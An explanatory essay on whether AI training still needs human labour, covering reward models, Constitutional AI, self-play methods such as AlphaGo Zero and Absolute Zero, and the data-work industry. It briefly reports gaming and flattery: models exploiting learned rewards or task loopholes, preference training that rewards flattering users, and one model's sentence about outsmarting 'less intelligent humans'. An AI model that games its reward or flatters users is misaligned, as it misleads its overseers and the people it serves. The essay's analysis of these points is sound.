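RLHF already saves some human work, because a reward model scores most of the answers. To train InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Across 33,000 prompts, a team of about 40 people therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

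The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the other answer)

The logistic function, σ, turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the rater's choice.

In the nervous presenter example, using invented scores, the reward model might first give the gentle reply 0.5 and the brisk one 1.5, although the rater prefers the gentle one. The gentle reply's score minus the brisk one's is −1, so the model's probability for the rater's choice is only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. An algorithm then adjusts the reward model's weights. If the scores move to 2 for the gentle reply and 0 for the brisk one, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

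The finished reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it had learned from about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two labelers agreed with each other. It predicted other labelers' choices about 70% of the time. It could therefore stand in for a human rater fairly well, and in the last stage of training it scored answers to 31,000 customer prompts that no one had labeled.

### Principles in place of harm ratings

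Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced one group of ratings, those about harm, with a model's judgments. Researchers at Anthropic wrote 16 principles for the model to apply. The first stage goes like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful gets a harmful request, such as how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and recommends an app for it.
2. Researchers' standing instructions tell the model to criticize its answer according to a principle chosen at random. It writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy.
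3. The model rewrites the answer, then goes through further rounds of criticism and rewriting.
4. Engineers train a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model compares them using a principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If it assigns an 80% probability to the first answer, that probability becomes the label. The rest works like RLHF, with a reward model trained on the labels.

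In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback," Bai and colleagues used a model instead of human raters to produce 182,831 comparisons about harm. But people still made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, about 43% of the total. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. The helpful model that criticized its own answers had also been trained on human ratings.

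Crowdworkers compared the finished models and judged the one trained with the new method less harmful than one trained on human harm ratings. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new method, because these workers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the older ratings came from a period when workers tended to reward dodging. A model trained on fresh human ratings, collected under the new instructions, might have done better.

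With too much training, the model began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts, so the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. They say their long-term aim is to make human supervision as effective as possible, rather than to remove it. A few sentences from a researcher can now replace tens of thousands of ratings, which gives the people who write those sentences more influence over the model.

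The judging model also relies on a meaning of "polite" that it learned from human text in pretraining, so the method depends on people's past judgments even where it uses no new ones.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by imitating expert moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that starts with random weights and repeats the following loop:

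1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its neural network's estimates of which moves are good and who is winning.
2. The simulations produce a better set of move probabilities than the network had by itself.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules of Go to find the winner.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the results of the simulations and the game.
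5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

The adjustment in step 4 reduces this loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

- ***z*** is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and ***v*** is the network's prediction of it.
- **π** is the list of move probabilities from the simulations, and **p** is the network's own list. The term that contains them multiplies each probability in **π** by the logarithm of the matching one in **p**, then adds up the results.
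- ***c*‖θ‖²** is a small penalty on large weights (θ), which discourages the network from fitting accidents in the data.

Neither term of the loss depends on what a person would have played. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for a game that the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it would be zero if the network had predicted 1. If the network gives two moves 50% each but the simulations favor them 80% to 20%, the second term is 0.69. It falls to 0.50, its lowest possible value here, if the network also moves to 80% and 20%.

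In about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves, but eventually played some previously unknown ones more often. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

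People still contributed a good deal. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring system, a network shaped to fit the 19-by-19 grid, and the knowledge that rotating the board doesn't change what a position means. They also tuned the search settings using an earlier run. None of this is labeling. People didn't need to label the results because the rules of Go determine who won, but no such rules determine which reply is best for someone panicking about a talk.

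### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go in this respect, because a program can often check whether an answer is right. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such checks to train a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human-written examples of how to reason.

The rewards came from two rules. One rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a program checked against a reference answer or a set of tests. The other rewarded it for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Guo and colleagues avoided a learned reward model because the model being trained can find ways to get high scores from such a reward model without doing the task.

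For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the others in the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write such an answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here is the calculation for a group of four, counting only correctness:

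| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.25) | Advantage (divided by 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The one correct answer is strongly reinforced because it is rare. If three of the four had been correct, each would have scored only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four get the same reward, no answer is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right, and people have to find enough of them.

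The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and only its most common answer was counted. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". Nobody had written examples of this behavior for the reinforcement learning.

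But people had written many of the questions. DeepSeek's collection for this kind of training included 26,000 math problems, many from exams and competitions, and 17,000 programming problems. It left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't easily check them. Even tests that a model writes can depend on people. For one set of programming problems, DeepSeek had a model generate test cases, then used contestants' correct solutions to remove faulty tests and their incorrect solutions to select tests that caught mistakes.

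DeepSeek had also trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. It did not deliberately add synthetic text, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this training let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. If they are right, some of the reasoning that seemed to appear by itself came from worked solutions written by people. How much is unclear, since nobody ran the same reinforcement learning on a model trained without such solutions.

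R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through an answer. To make the later DeepSeek-R1 pleasant to use, the company brought back human annotators, who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A model then imitated their edits on more examples, and people checked the results. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for DeepSeek-R1, while the math score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. The human work seems to have affected how the model communicated more than how well it solved problems, although the later training included more than these edits.

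### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to supply questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. The model proposes a short program and an input, such as a program that reverses a list and the list 1, 2, 3. Python, a programming language, runs the program and records the output. The model then has to solve one of three kinds of problem:

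- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that would give a certain output;
- write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Python checks the model's solution, which gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model also gets a reward for proposing the problem. This reward is 0 if the model solves the problem on every attempt or on none, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. For example, a problem solved once in four attempts gets 0.75. This pushes the model toward problems that are hard but not impossible.

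The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it. Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on coding and math tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6.

That result is impressive, but training on human questions still worked better in some comparisons. On math alone, the self-taught model scored 39.1, while a model trained on 484,000 curated examples scored 45.8. When Zhao and colleagues started from a different base model, Llama 3.1, training on human-curated questions scored 20.5 and their method scored 19.2.

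The base model also made a large difference. Average scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A version already specialized in code started with lower math scores than the general version but finished with slightly higher ones. "Zero data" refers only to the absence of added questions or answers, since these models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

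The researchers also designed the three kinds of problem, chose the reward formulas and banned programs from using software that could damage the computer. The Llama version once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange sentence is weak evidence about what a model will do, but Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that someone still needs to oversee such training.

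### Successors in 2026

Researchers have since extended training on problems that models write for themselves beyond short programs. Their methods are hard to compare because they are tested on different tasks, but two have especially bold claims made for them by their own developers. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports training agents to use software tools with no human data, and says they handled new tasks better than agents trained on fixed datasets from people. It also says that proposing and solving problems should be separate roles so that the two kinds of learning don't interfere, whereas Absolute Zero trained one model to do both. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that search agents trained without prepared questions and answers matched or beat strong competitors trained with supervision.

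*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, SSR, in which one model plants bugs in software and then fixes them. This is closer to real programming, but the model needs existing software to work on.

Some newer methods use more human material than Absolute Zero did. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few brings back labeled examples, and SPICE makes its questions and answers from documents. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people wrote those documents, and treats fully self-driven improvement as an unsolved problem. Agent0 takes the majority answer among a model's own attempts as correct. This requires no human answers, but training will reward any mistake that most attempts share.

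The main obstacle is checking the model's output. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) says that most of this research deals with code and math, where automatic checkers already exist, and *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) says much the same. Both introduce methods for tasks that are harder to check, so stressing the limits of earlier work helps their case. But DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion from its own experience. It couldn't build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so it used human annotation and kept the reinforcement learning short.

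Fewer labels may not mean much less human work overall, either. When one model sets tasks for another, people no longer have to write the tasks, but *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (2026) notes that engineers have to design and manage a complicated system of agents. The work moves from many annotators to a few specialists.

The table sets out the human input that each method still uses:

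| Method | Human examples | Human ratings | Human-written rules or tests | Human text in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Replies to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Instructions for labelers | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Many prompts and a few sample critiques | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness; none of harm | 16 principles | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | The rules and scoring of Go | None |
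| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Questions and reference answers, but no worked solutions | None | Answer checks, code tests and a format rule | Yes |
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program | None | Problem types, reward formulas and safety limits | Yes |
| Tool-R0 and Dr. Zero | No prepared questions and answers, by their own accounts | None, by the same accounts | Tools and the design of the training loop | Yes |

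Only AlphaGo Zero did without human text. Every language model in the table learned from it before the label-saving method began.

### Less human data, more autonomy?

AlphaGo Zero needs no help during a game, but it can only place a stone or pass. Google DeepMind (2017) says its only input is the stones on the board. Engineers would have to replace the rules, the scoring and probably the shape of the network before it could learn a different game. A coding agent starts from trillions of tokens of human text, and the measurements of deployed agents show that it can work unattended for hours on tasks that nobody laid out step by step. Training a system with fewer human examples therefore does not necessarily let it do more tasks on its own.

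The AlphaGo Zero experiment allows a fairer comparison than one between Go and programming, because Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on human games. The second network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in strength within a day. Training on human games changed how well the network played and in which style, but both programs chose every move without a person's help.

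Zhao and colleagues compared a model that made its own training problems with one trained on 57,000 curated examples. Both models took the tests unaided, and their scores differed by less than two points.

A model's operational autonomy can also change while the amount of human data used to train it stays the same. The same weights can be used in a coding agent that asks for approval before every command or in one that works alone overnight.

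Learning without human examples also doesn't guarantee that a system can work without human help. A robot might teach itself to walk entirely by trial and error but be unable to get up when it falls. If it falls every ten minutes, someone has to stand beside it all day. That robot needs far more help than a coding agent, even though it relies less on human examples.

Claims about "autonomous" learning can obscure the difference between training without human help and working without it afterward. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days without human intervention, so its training had a high degree of operational autonomy. *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* claims "fully autonomous self-evolution" for its method. That claim is also about how a model improves, so a buyer who wants to know whether the finished agent can handle a week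 of customer emails would still have to test it on those emails.

Training on human data may even reduce how much help a language model needs while it works. A model trained without human text couldn't understand a request for slides, let alone infer that a talk for schoolchildren needs fewer charts than one for accountants, so someone would have to spell out every such choice. A model trained on millions of pages about talks, children and accountants can make many of those choices itself because it has learned from so many people's work.

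## Whether AI still needs its human workforce, and what that would show

Training methods that need fewer labels don't necessarily reduce the number of people AI companies pay, because developers can use the savings to train more. In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues called micro-work a "structural component" of making AI and predicted that it would last even after the technology matured.

### The 2020 prediction

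Tubaro and colleagues drew on fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018 to argue that AI would keep needing human workers. Most uses of machine learning need fresh data as conditions change, and people have to check a system's results regardless of how it was trained. Companies will also use people instead of software wherever people cost less. Better tools would change the work but not end it. For example, software could already tell a dog from another animal, so clients wanted workers to mark finer details.

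They also thought no other kind of machine learning was ready to replace learning from labeled examples. They wrote that reinforcement learning "can only be applied to specific domains such as games", where a simulation can supply the data. Elsewhere it needed too much data and computing time, and its results didn't carry over well to other tasks.

Reinforcement learning has since moved past that limit. DeepSeek used it for mathematics and programming, and developers now use it for office work such as filling in spreadsheets, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. But much of this training also takes place in simulations that people have to build. Tubaro and colleagues were wrong about where reinforcement learning would work, but its spread has created more of the human work they expected to last.

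### The end of Mechanical Turk

In August 2026, Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September, after 21 years. Amazon claimed in its documentation that the service had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but didn't say how many were still active, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that Amazon had already stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk and two related services in July.

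AI may have contributed to Mechanical Turk's closure. Researchers in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to do their tasks, so customers who paid for human answers may often have received a model's. But Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment". Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organizer, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers moved to competitors. The Next Web reports that the market for labeled data has grown, with newer firms selling expert work. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former worker on the platform, writes of its workers that "their labor is still needed".

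A marketplace can close because its competitors did better, so the closure is weak evidence that AI needs fewer people. It does suggest the market for very short, cheap tasks is less secure than it looked in 2020. Tubaro and colleagues allowed for this by saying that the work needn't be "micro" or go through a platform. That is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to refute. If a two-cent image tag and an accountant's day spent writing one difficult exercise both fulfill the prediction, only a collapse in every kind of human data work would count against it.

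### From labels to training environments

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that low-paid workers doing simple labeling could once supply most of what AI developers needed, but that this is no longer enough because models have mastered the basics. Their company, Mechanize, sells more difficult training material, so it benefits if developers believe this. But Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now sell training environments too.

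A training environment is a practice version of the setting in which an agent will work, such as a copy of Excel with a company's sales figures in it. The agent might have to make a table of revenue by region, which a program then compares with a reference answer. When there is no single right answer, another model can score the attempt against a rubric, a written list of what good work should contain. The slide-making agent could train this way, since making slides from a brief is one of the tasks now in demand.

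This kind of training needs people to build the copy of the software, write the task and decide how to grade it. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Much of the effort goes into closing loopholes. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution, or find the corrected code in a later version of the project that someone forgot to remove. If the model fails every time, another person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to check that the task can be done.

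Tasks also become less useful for training as a model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. Developers therefore have a reason to keep hiring people to write new ones even if the world doesn't change. But models may learn to write the harder tasks themselves, as Absolute Zero did with short programs.

Developers want this material partly because people's ratings of which answer they prefer are a crude signal. *Feeding the machine* explains that a model can more easily learn to tell users they've made an excellent point than to check facts against reliable sources.

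Some people doing the new work earn far more than earlier data workers. Labelbox, a data firm that supplies OpenAI, says about 20% of its contractors earn over $90 an hour, according to the news site ForkLog. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports that data workers in the International Labour Organization's 2022–23 surveys earned about $1.10 an hour in Kenya and $2.20 to $3.90 in India.

Skill doesn't explain the whole gap. Up to half of the Kenyan workers, and slightly more than half of the Indian ones, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Besiroglu and colleagues call the earlier workforce "low-skill", but they may be judging the workers by their tasks.

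### What Mercor's figures show

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to train and test AI models. Its finances are better known than those of most data firms, though the figures come largely from the company, leaked documents and analysts' estimates.

The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. These figures include the money Mercor pays its contractors. According to a financial document obtained by The Information, Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子's Chinese summary of that story, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*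 (2026).

Payments to contractors give some idea of the hours people work, which revenue doesn't measure. Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors in February 2026 and paid them over $1.5 million a day. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it was paying more than $4 million a day by July. If total hours hadn't increased, average hourly pay would have had to rise to about 2.7 times its February level in five months. That seems unlikely, so Mercor's contractors were probably working many more hours in total.

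Mercor's count of its workers is less informative. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the November 2026 announcement of the company's $20 billion valuation, chief executive Brendan Foody (2026) claims "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI. If two-thirds of Sacra's $3 billion went to five million people, each would get about a dollar a day, so most of them can't be doing regular work for Mercor.

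Mercor may also have grown partly by taking on work from former customers of its competitor Scale AI. Scale, once one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but Meta has since mostly absorbed it, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Feeding the machine* cites a Reuters report that Surge was considering raising money at a valuation of $15 billion. That valuation reflects what investors expected Surge to earn, and doesn't show how many people it pays.

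Tubaro and colleagues cited an industry estimate that companies spent over $500 million on producing and labeling AI data in 2018 and would spend $1.2 billion by 2023. If Sacra's figure is right, Mercor's annualized revenue alone is now more than twice the 2023 forecast. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the difference is large enough to suggest that spending on human data has grown considerably since 2020.

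What will happen next is less clear. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. But PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which OpenAI's spending on acquiring training data falls from $500 million a year. The two forecasts may cover different things, since a developer can acquire training data without paying experts to write tasks, for example by licensing a newspaper's archive.

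### More hours in total, fewer for each attempt

The total amount of human work can rise while each unit of training needs less of it. Suppose a laboratory uses reinforcement learning on a much larger scale in its second year than in its first (all the numbers are invented):

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the model makes in training | 2 million | 20 million |
| Total human work | 100,000 hours | 400,000 hours |
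| Human work per attempt | 3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The laboratory needs four times as many hours of human work in total, although each attempt needs 60% less. A labor scholar who reported that AI depends on more human work than ever would be right, and so would an engineer who reported that it is learning to do with less.

One estimate suggests that each attempt a model makes at a training task may need little human work. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model tries each task 64 times in a training run and that developers use the task in five runs. Those 320 attempts cost about $2,400 in computing. If a task costs $1,000 and all of that money pays for work at $100 an hour, people spend ten hours on it, or less than two minutes per attempt. Developers don't appear to publish how this figure has changed over time.

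Mercor expects to pay contractors a smaller share of its revenue. According to 茄子's summary, the company forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue, down from about two-thirds, though they would still receive more in total if revenue doubled.

People already account for a fairly small part of what AI companies spend. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, and they put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion. But an input can be essential even if it accounts for little of the spending. Mechanize similarly argues that spending heavily on either human-made tasks or computing power is wasteful if a developer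 neglects the other.

If agents write more of an AI laboratory's code, the laboratory may employ fewer engineers, or it may employ more because cheaper code lets it run more experiments. OpenAI reports that its agents finish some research tasks unaided and that other models helped supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra. These reports, which concern OpenAI's own products, suggest that people do a smaller share of some kinds of work than before, but they don't show whether the total amount of human work is falling.

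Trying to automate research may even create more data work for a while. OpenAI aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and SemiAnalysis expects that reaching such goals will take a lot of data and carefully chosen tasks. Some of this work is routine programming, such as copying existing websites for agents to practice on, and laboratories outsource much of it. Agents can do some of this programming, but a researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites people now make with AI are too buggy to be useful.

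### What a decline would show

If the amount of human work eventually falls, that would weaken some of the critics' claims more than others. The claim most at risk is that AI will always need new human work to keep improving. A fall in hours per attempt wouldn't refute it, since total hours might still be rising. A fall in total hours would be better evidence against it, but only if AI kept improving. If hours fell because investors lost interest and data firms laid off their workers, models might stop getting better. Tubaro and colleagues exclude that case from their prediction.

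A developer would most clearly refute the claim that AI will always need human data work by producing several generations of better general-purpose models with no new human answers, ratings, tasks or checks. AlphaGo Zero came close to this in Go, but no developer has done it with general-purpose models. Such a success would not show that critics were wrong to say that the AI of 2020 or 2026 needed human data work.

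A decline in training work wouldn't by itself show how much human help deployed systems need. Mercor (2025) compares filing taxes, which people pay for repeatedly, with teaching a model to file them, which it treats as a one-time cost. One company could have thousands of accountants spend a year training an agent that might then file returns without them. Another could buy no new training data but pay staff to correct every return its agent prepared. The second agent would need more help in use, though it took less human work to train.

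Mercor's comparison is slightly too simple, because tax rules change. If accountants have to teach the model the new rules every year, some of the cost recurs and the agent has upkeep dependence.

Fewer data workers wouldn't show that companies had stopped faking automation either, since a firm can hide people behind a service without training a model. They also wouldn't disprove the claim that talk of autonomy serves business interests, though Mercor and Lionbridge profit from the opposite message, that AI needs people. Mercor's Foody writes that AI "is only as useful as the human expertise behind it".

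### Can anyone test the stored-work claim?

The claim that AI's abilities consist of past human work would still hold if every data worker stopped tomorrow. Even if a model were trained entirely on another model's answers, its abilities would come partly from the people who wrote the text that the earlier model learned from.

In its broadest form, the claim that AI depends on human labor can't be refuted by any system that people built. If a model needed no labels, a critic could point to the web pages it had read, or to its engineers if it had read none. That doesn't make the claim false, but because it fits any result, it can't be used to predict whether the next model will need a million hours of new human work or none.

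Researchers can test narrower versions of this question by training two models that differ only in one body of human work. Silver and colleagues came close to this when they compared a Go network trained on human games with one trained through self-play. For a language model, a laboratory could train one version with the experts' tasks and one without them. If the success rate fell from 60% to 45% without the tasks (invented numbers), the experts' work would account for 15 percentage points in that setup.

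Tests that remove one group's work at a time can't always divide the credit, because different groups' work can overlap. If a model could learn the same algebra from textbooks or online forums, removing either source might do little harm, but removing both could do serious harm. Separate tests would then make each group's work look unimportant, even though the model needed at least one of them.

Kirk makes the stored-work claim in Marx's terms, but he also writes that current AI systems "function only through the exploitation of human labor". He concedes that a future AI might perform the hidden labor on its own, so events could overturn this second claim. The concession is also hard to reconcile with his view that only living labor can animate AI, since such a system would need no living data workers.

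Kirk could reply that he means only AI under present conditions, but he would then be accepting that AI may not always need data workers. He could also reply that people would still have to run the power stations and make the chips, but that point is about self-sufficiency and would apply equally to a refrigerator.

Payrolls may not show whether AI has taken over the hidden work, because the number of paid workers could stay high after models had begun to do much of it. The Mechanical Turk workers who gave their tasks to a model were still paid, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that data firms struggle to make sure their contractors aren't "just using LLMs" (large language models).

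## What field studies of data work can and cannot establish

Researchers survey data workers, interview them or sit beside them to learn what the workers do all day and whether anyone uses the results, which a payroll doesn't show. Much of what the public knows about hidden labor comes from these field studies. Writers also cite them as evidence of what machines can do, but fieldwork is usually a weaker way to find that out.

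### Who the researchers met

Starting in 2013, Gray and Suri spent five years studying four platforms: Mechanical Turk, Microsoft's internal platform UHRS, the start-up LeadGenius, and Amara, a nonprofit site for captions and translations. Gray is an anthropologist, and Suri is a computer scientist who had run experiments on such platforms for years while knowing little about the people taking part. Microsoft Research's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions* describes the project after two years, when the team had 2,762 surveys, 138 interviews in India and 52 in the United States. In a recorded talk, *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd*, Suri mentions 19 months of ethnographic fieldwork, which means spending time with people where they live and work. By the end, the team had more than 200 interviews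 and tens of thousands of survey responses.

One woman in Chennai, India, earned about $350 a month from ghost work, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and was the highest earner in her town. We can learn from her interview what the money meant to her, but not whether she is typical. Gray and Suri therefore also used 1,729 surveys about workers' motives. Depending on the platform, between 46% and 71% of workers said they did the work mainly for the money.

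In France, Tubaro and colleagues drew on several sources from 2017 and 2018. They listed micro-work platforms using the platforms' websites and press kits, and interviewed three clients and platform owners in depth. They also posted a 25-minute questionnaire as a paid task on a French platform, Foule Factory, and received 908 complete responses. Their 2020 paper uses only one question from the questionnaire, which asked people to describe their last task. They invited 72 respondents to follow-up interviews, and separately interviewed 14 French workers on other platforms and three workers in Africa.

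Tubaro and colleagues expected to find that micro-work supplies training data and that AI's need for it is lasting. They write that these expectations "are not hypotheses to be tested" in the strict sense, but starting points that they could revise. The interviews changed their view of what the work is for, because they had expected only preparation but also heard about verification and impersonation. The interviews were a weaker test of whether the need will last. Two years of fieldwork can show that companies need workers now, but whether they will still need them later also depends on how the technology develops.

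In *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, Xu and Hauser (2024) describe the research behind Just Tech's essay, which gives Xu's name as Miller. Over a year, they visited a university robotics laboratory 45 times, for two to five hours each, or 90 to 225 hours in total. They followed 16 roboticists on two projects and interviewed seven of them. One project was a humanoid they call Dra, and the other was BBot, a chair-shaped robot meant to carry hospital patients. Xu and Hauser later checked their findings with the roboticists.

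Workers also help run such research. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. They found that the bad conditions reported in poorer countries are also widespread in American data work. The Data Workers' Inquiry is also participatory, and the anthropology blog CASTAC describes it as research with workers rather than on them. A union has a reason to look for bad conditions, but workers may tell it things they would hide from a stranger.

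### What they establish well

Fieldworkers can find jobs that companies haven't announced. In 2018, Tubaro and colleagues interviewed J., who corrected a virtual assistant's transcriptions. News reports about people listening to virtual assistant recordings caused a public outcry only in spring 2019.

Field studies can also show what the work demands. Joan, a Mechanical Turk worker in Houston, makes about $40 in a ten-hour day, partly by judging pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. A., a French worker, checked terrorist videos for 30 hours a week after the attacks of 2015 and 2016. A buyer could test how many such videos a content filter catches, but the test would not show what A. had to watch.

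Fieldwork is especially useful for checking claims that an AI system works without human help. Williams and Miceli cite research on workers in Madagascar who watched the video feeds from supposedly AI-powered smart cameras, day and night, and picked out anything unusual. One such site is enough to refute a claim that software alone watches those cameras, but refuting a claim that people rarely watch them would require counting how often they do.

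Close observation can also correct an appealing account. Just Tech's essay doesn't make clear whether anyone was steering the humanoid on the night it opened a bottle. Xu and Hauser label their field note about that night "Dra teleoperation", so a person was almost certainly moving the arm, which means the robot had no operational autonomy in that movement. But it isn't clear that its engineers claimed any. Xu and Hauser closely describe one demo video in which Dra cooks ramen, and its title called it a "VR teleoperation demo" (VR is virtual reality). The essay says the demo video would show a robot completing a task on its own, and doesn't mention this label.

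The paper and the essay also interpret the same year of fieldwork differently. The paper describes engineers who keep out of the picture as caring for their robot, much as a nurse might groom a patient before a family visit. The essay says they are keeping up a "masquerade". The field notes can establish that the engineers kept out of the picture, but not whether the video misled anyone. That would require asking its viewers, and Xu and Hauser interviewed only roboticists.

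### What workers have no way of knowing

A worker's account is weaker evidence of how much a task contributed to an AI system's abilities, because even an honest worker may not know what the data is for or whether the client ever used it. In one task on Foule Factory, workers marked roads and tracks in photographs and noted whether the ground was sand, pebbles or something else. Some thought the pictures were for a video game, and others for a census of racetracks. Williams and Miceli report that workers who upload selfies or record their voices aren't told what kind of system will be trained on them.

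The clients, known as requesters, should know more. But *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), one of the few studies to start from their side, notes that they usually highlight only the data they consider good. Their accounts therefore leave out rejected labels, which may have taken just as long to make.

Platforms often give the same task to several people and keep the majority's answer, which makes one person's contribution even harder to judge. Suppose five people label each picture "dog" or "other", each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One person's label changes the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens for about 5% of pictures. Yet the majority is wrong for only about 0.9% of pictures, compared with 10% for a single labeler. Each worker could truthfully say that their label rarely changed the result, although together they made the data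 much more reliable. An interviewer therefore can't work out the value of the group's labels by adding up what its members say.

A fieldworker would also struggle to measure how often a system gets help, because helpers see an unrepresentative sample of its work. Joan sees the pictures that users flagged and software couldn't settle, not the ones it handled alone. A remote assistant who answers 200 requests from driverless cars likewise sees only the cars that sent them. A researcher who rides in the cars may miss the help entirely. If one trip in 100 needs help, the researcher has about a 60% chance of seeing none in 50 trips.

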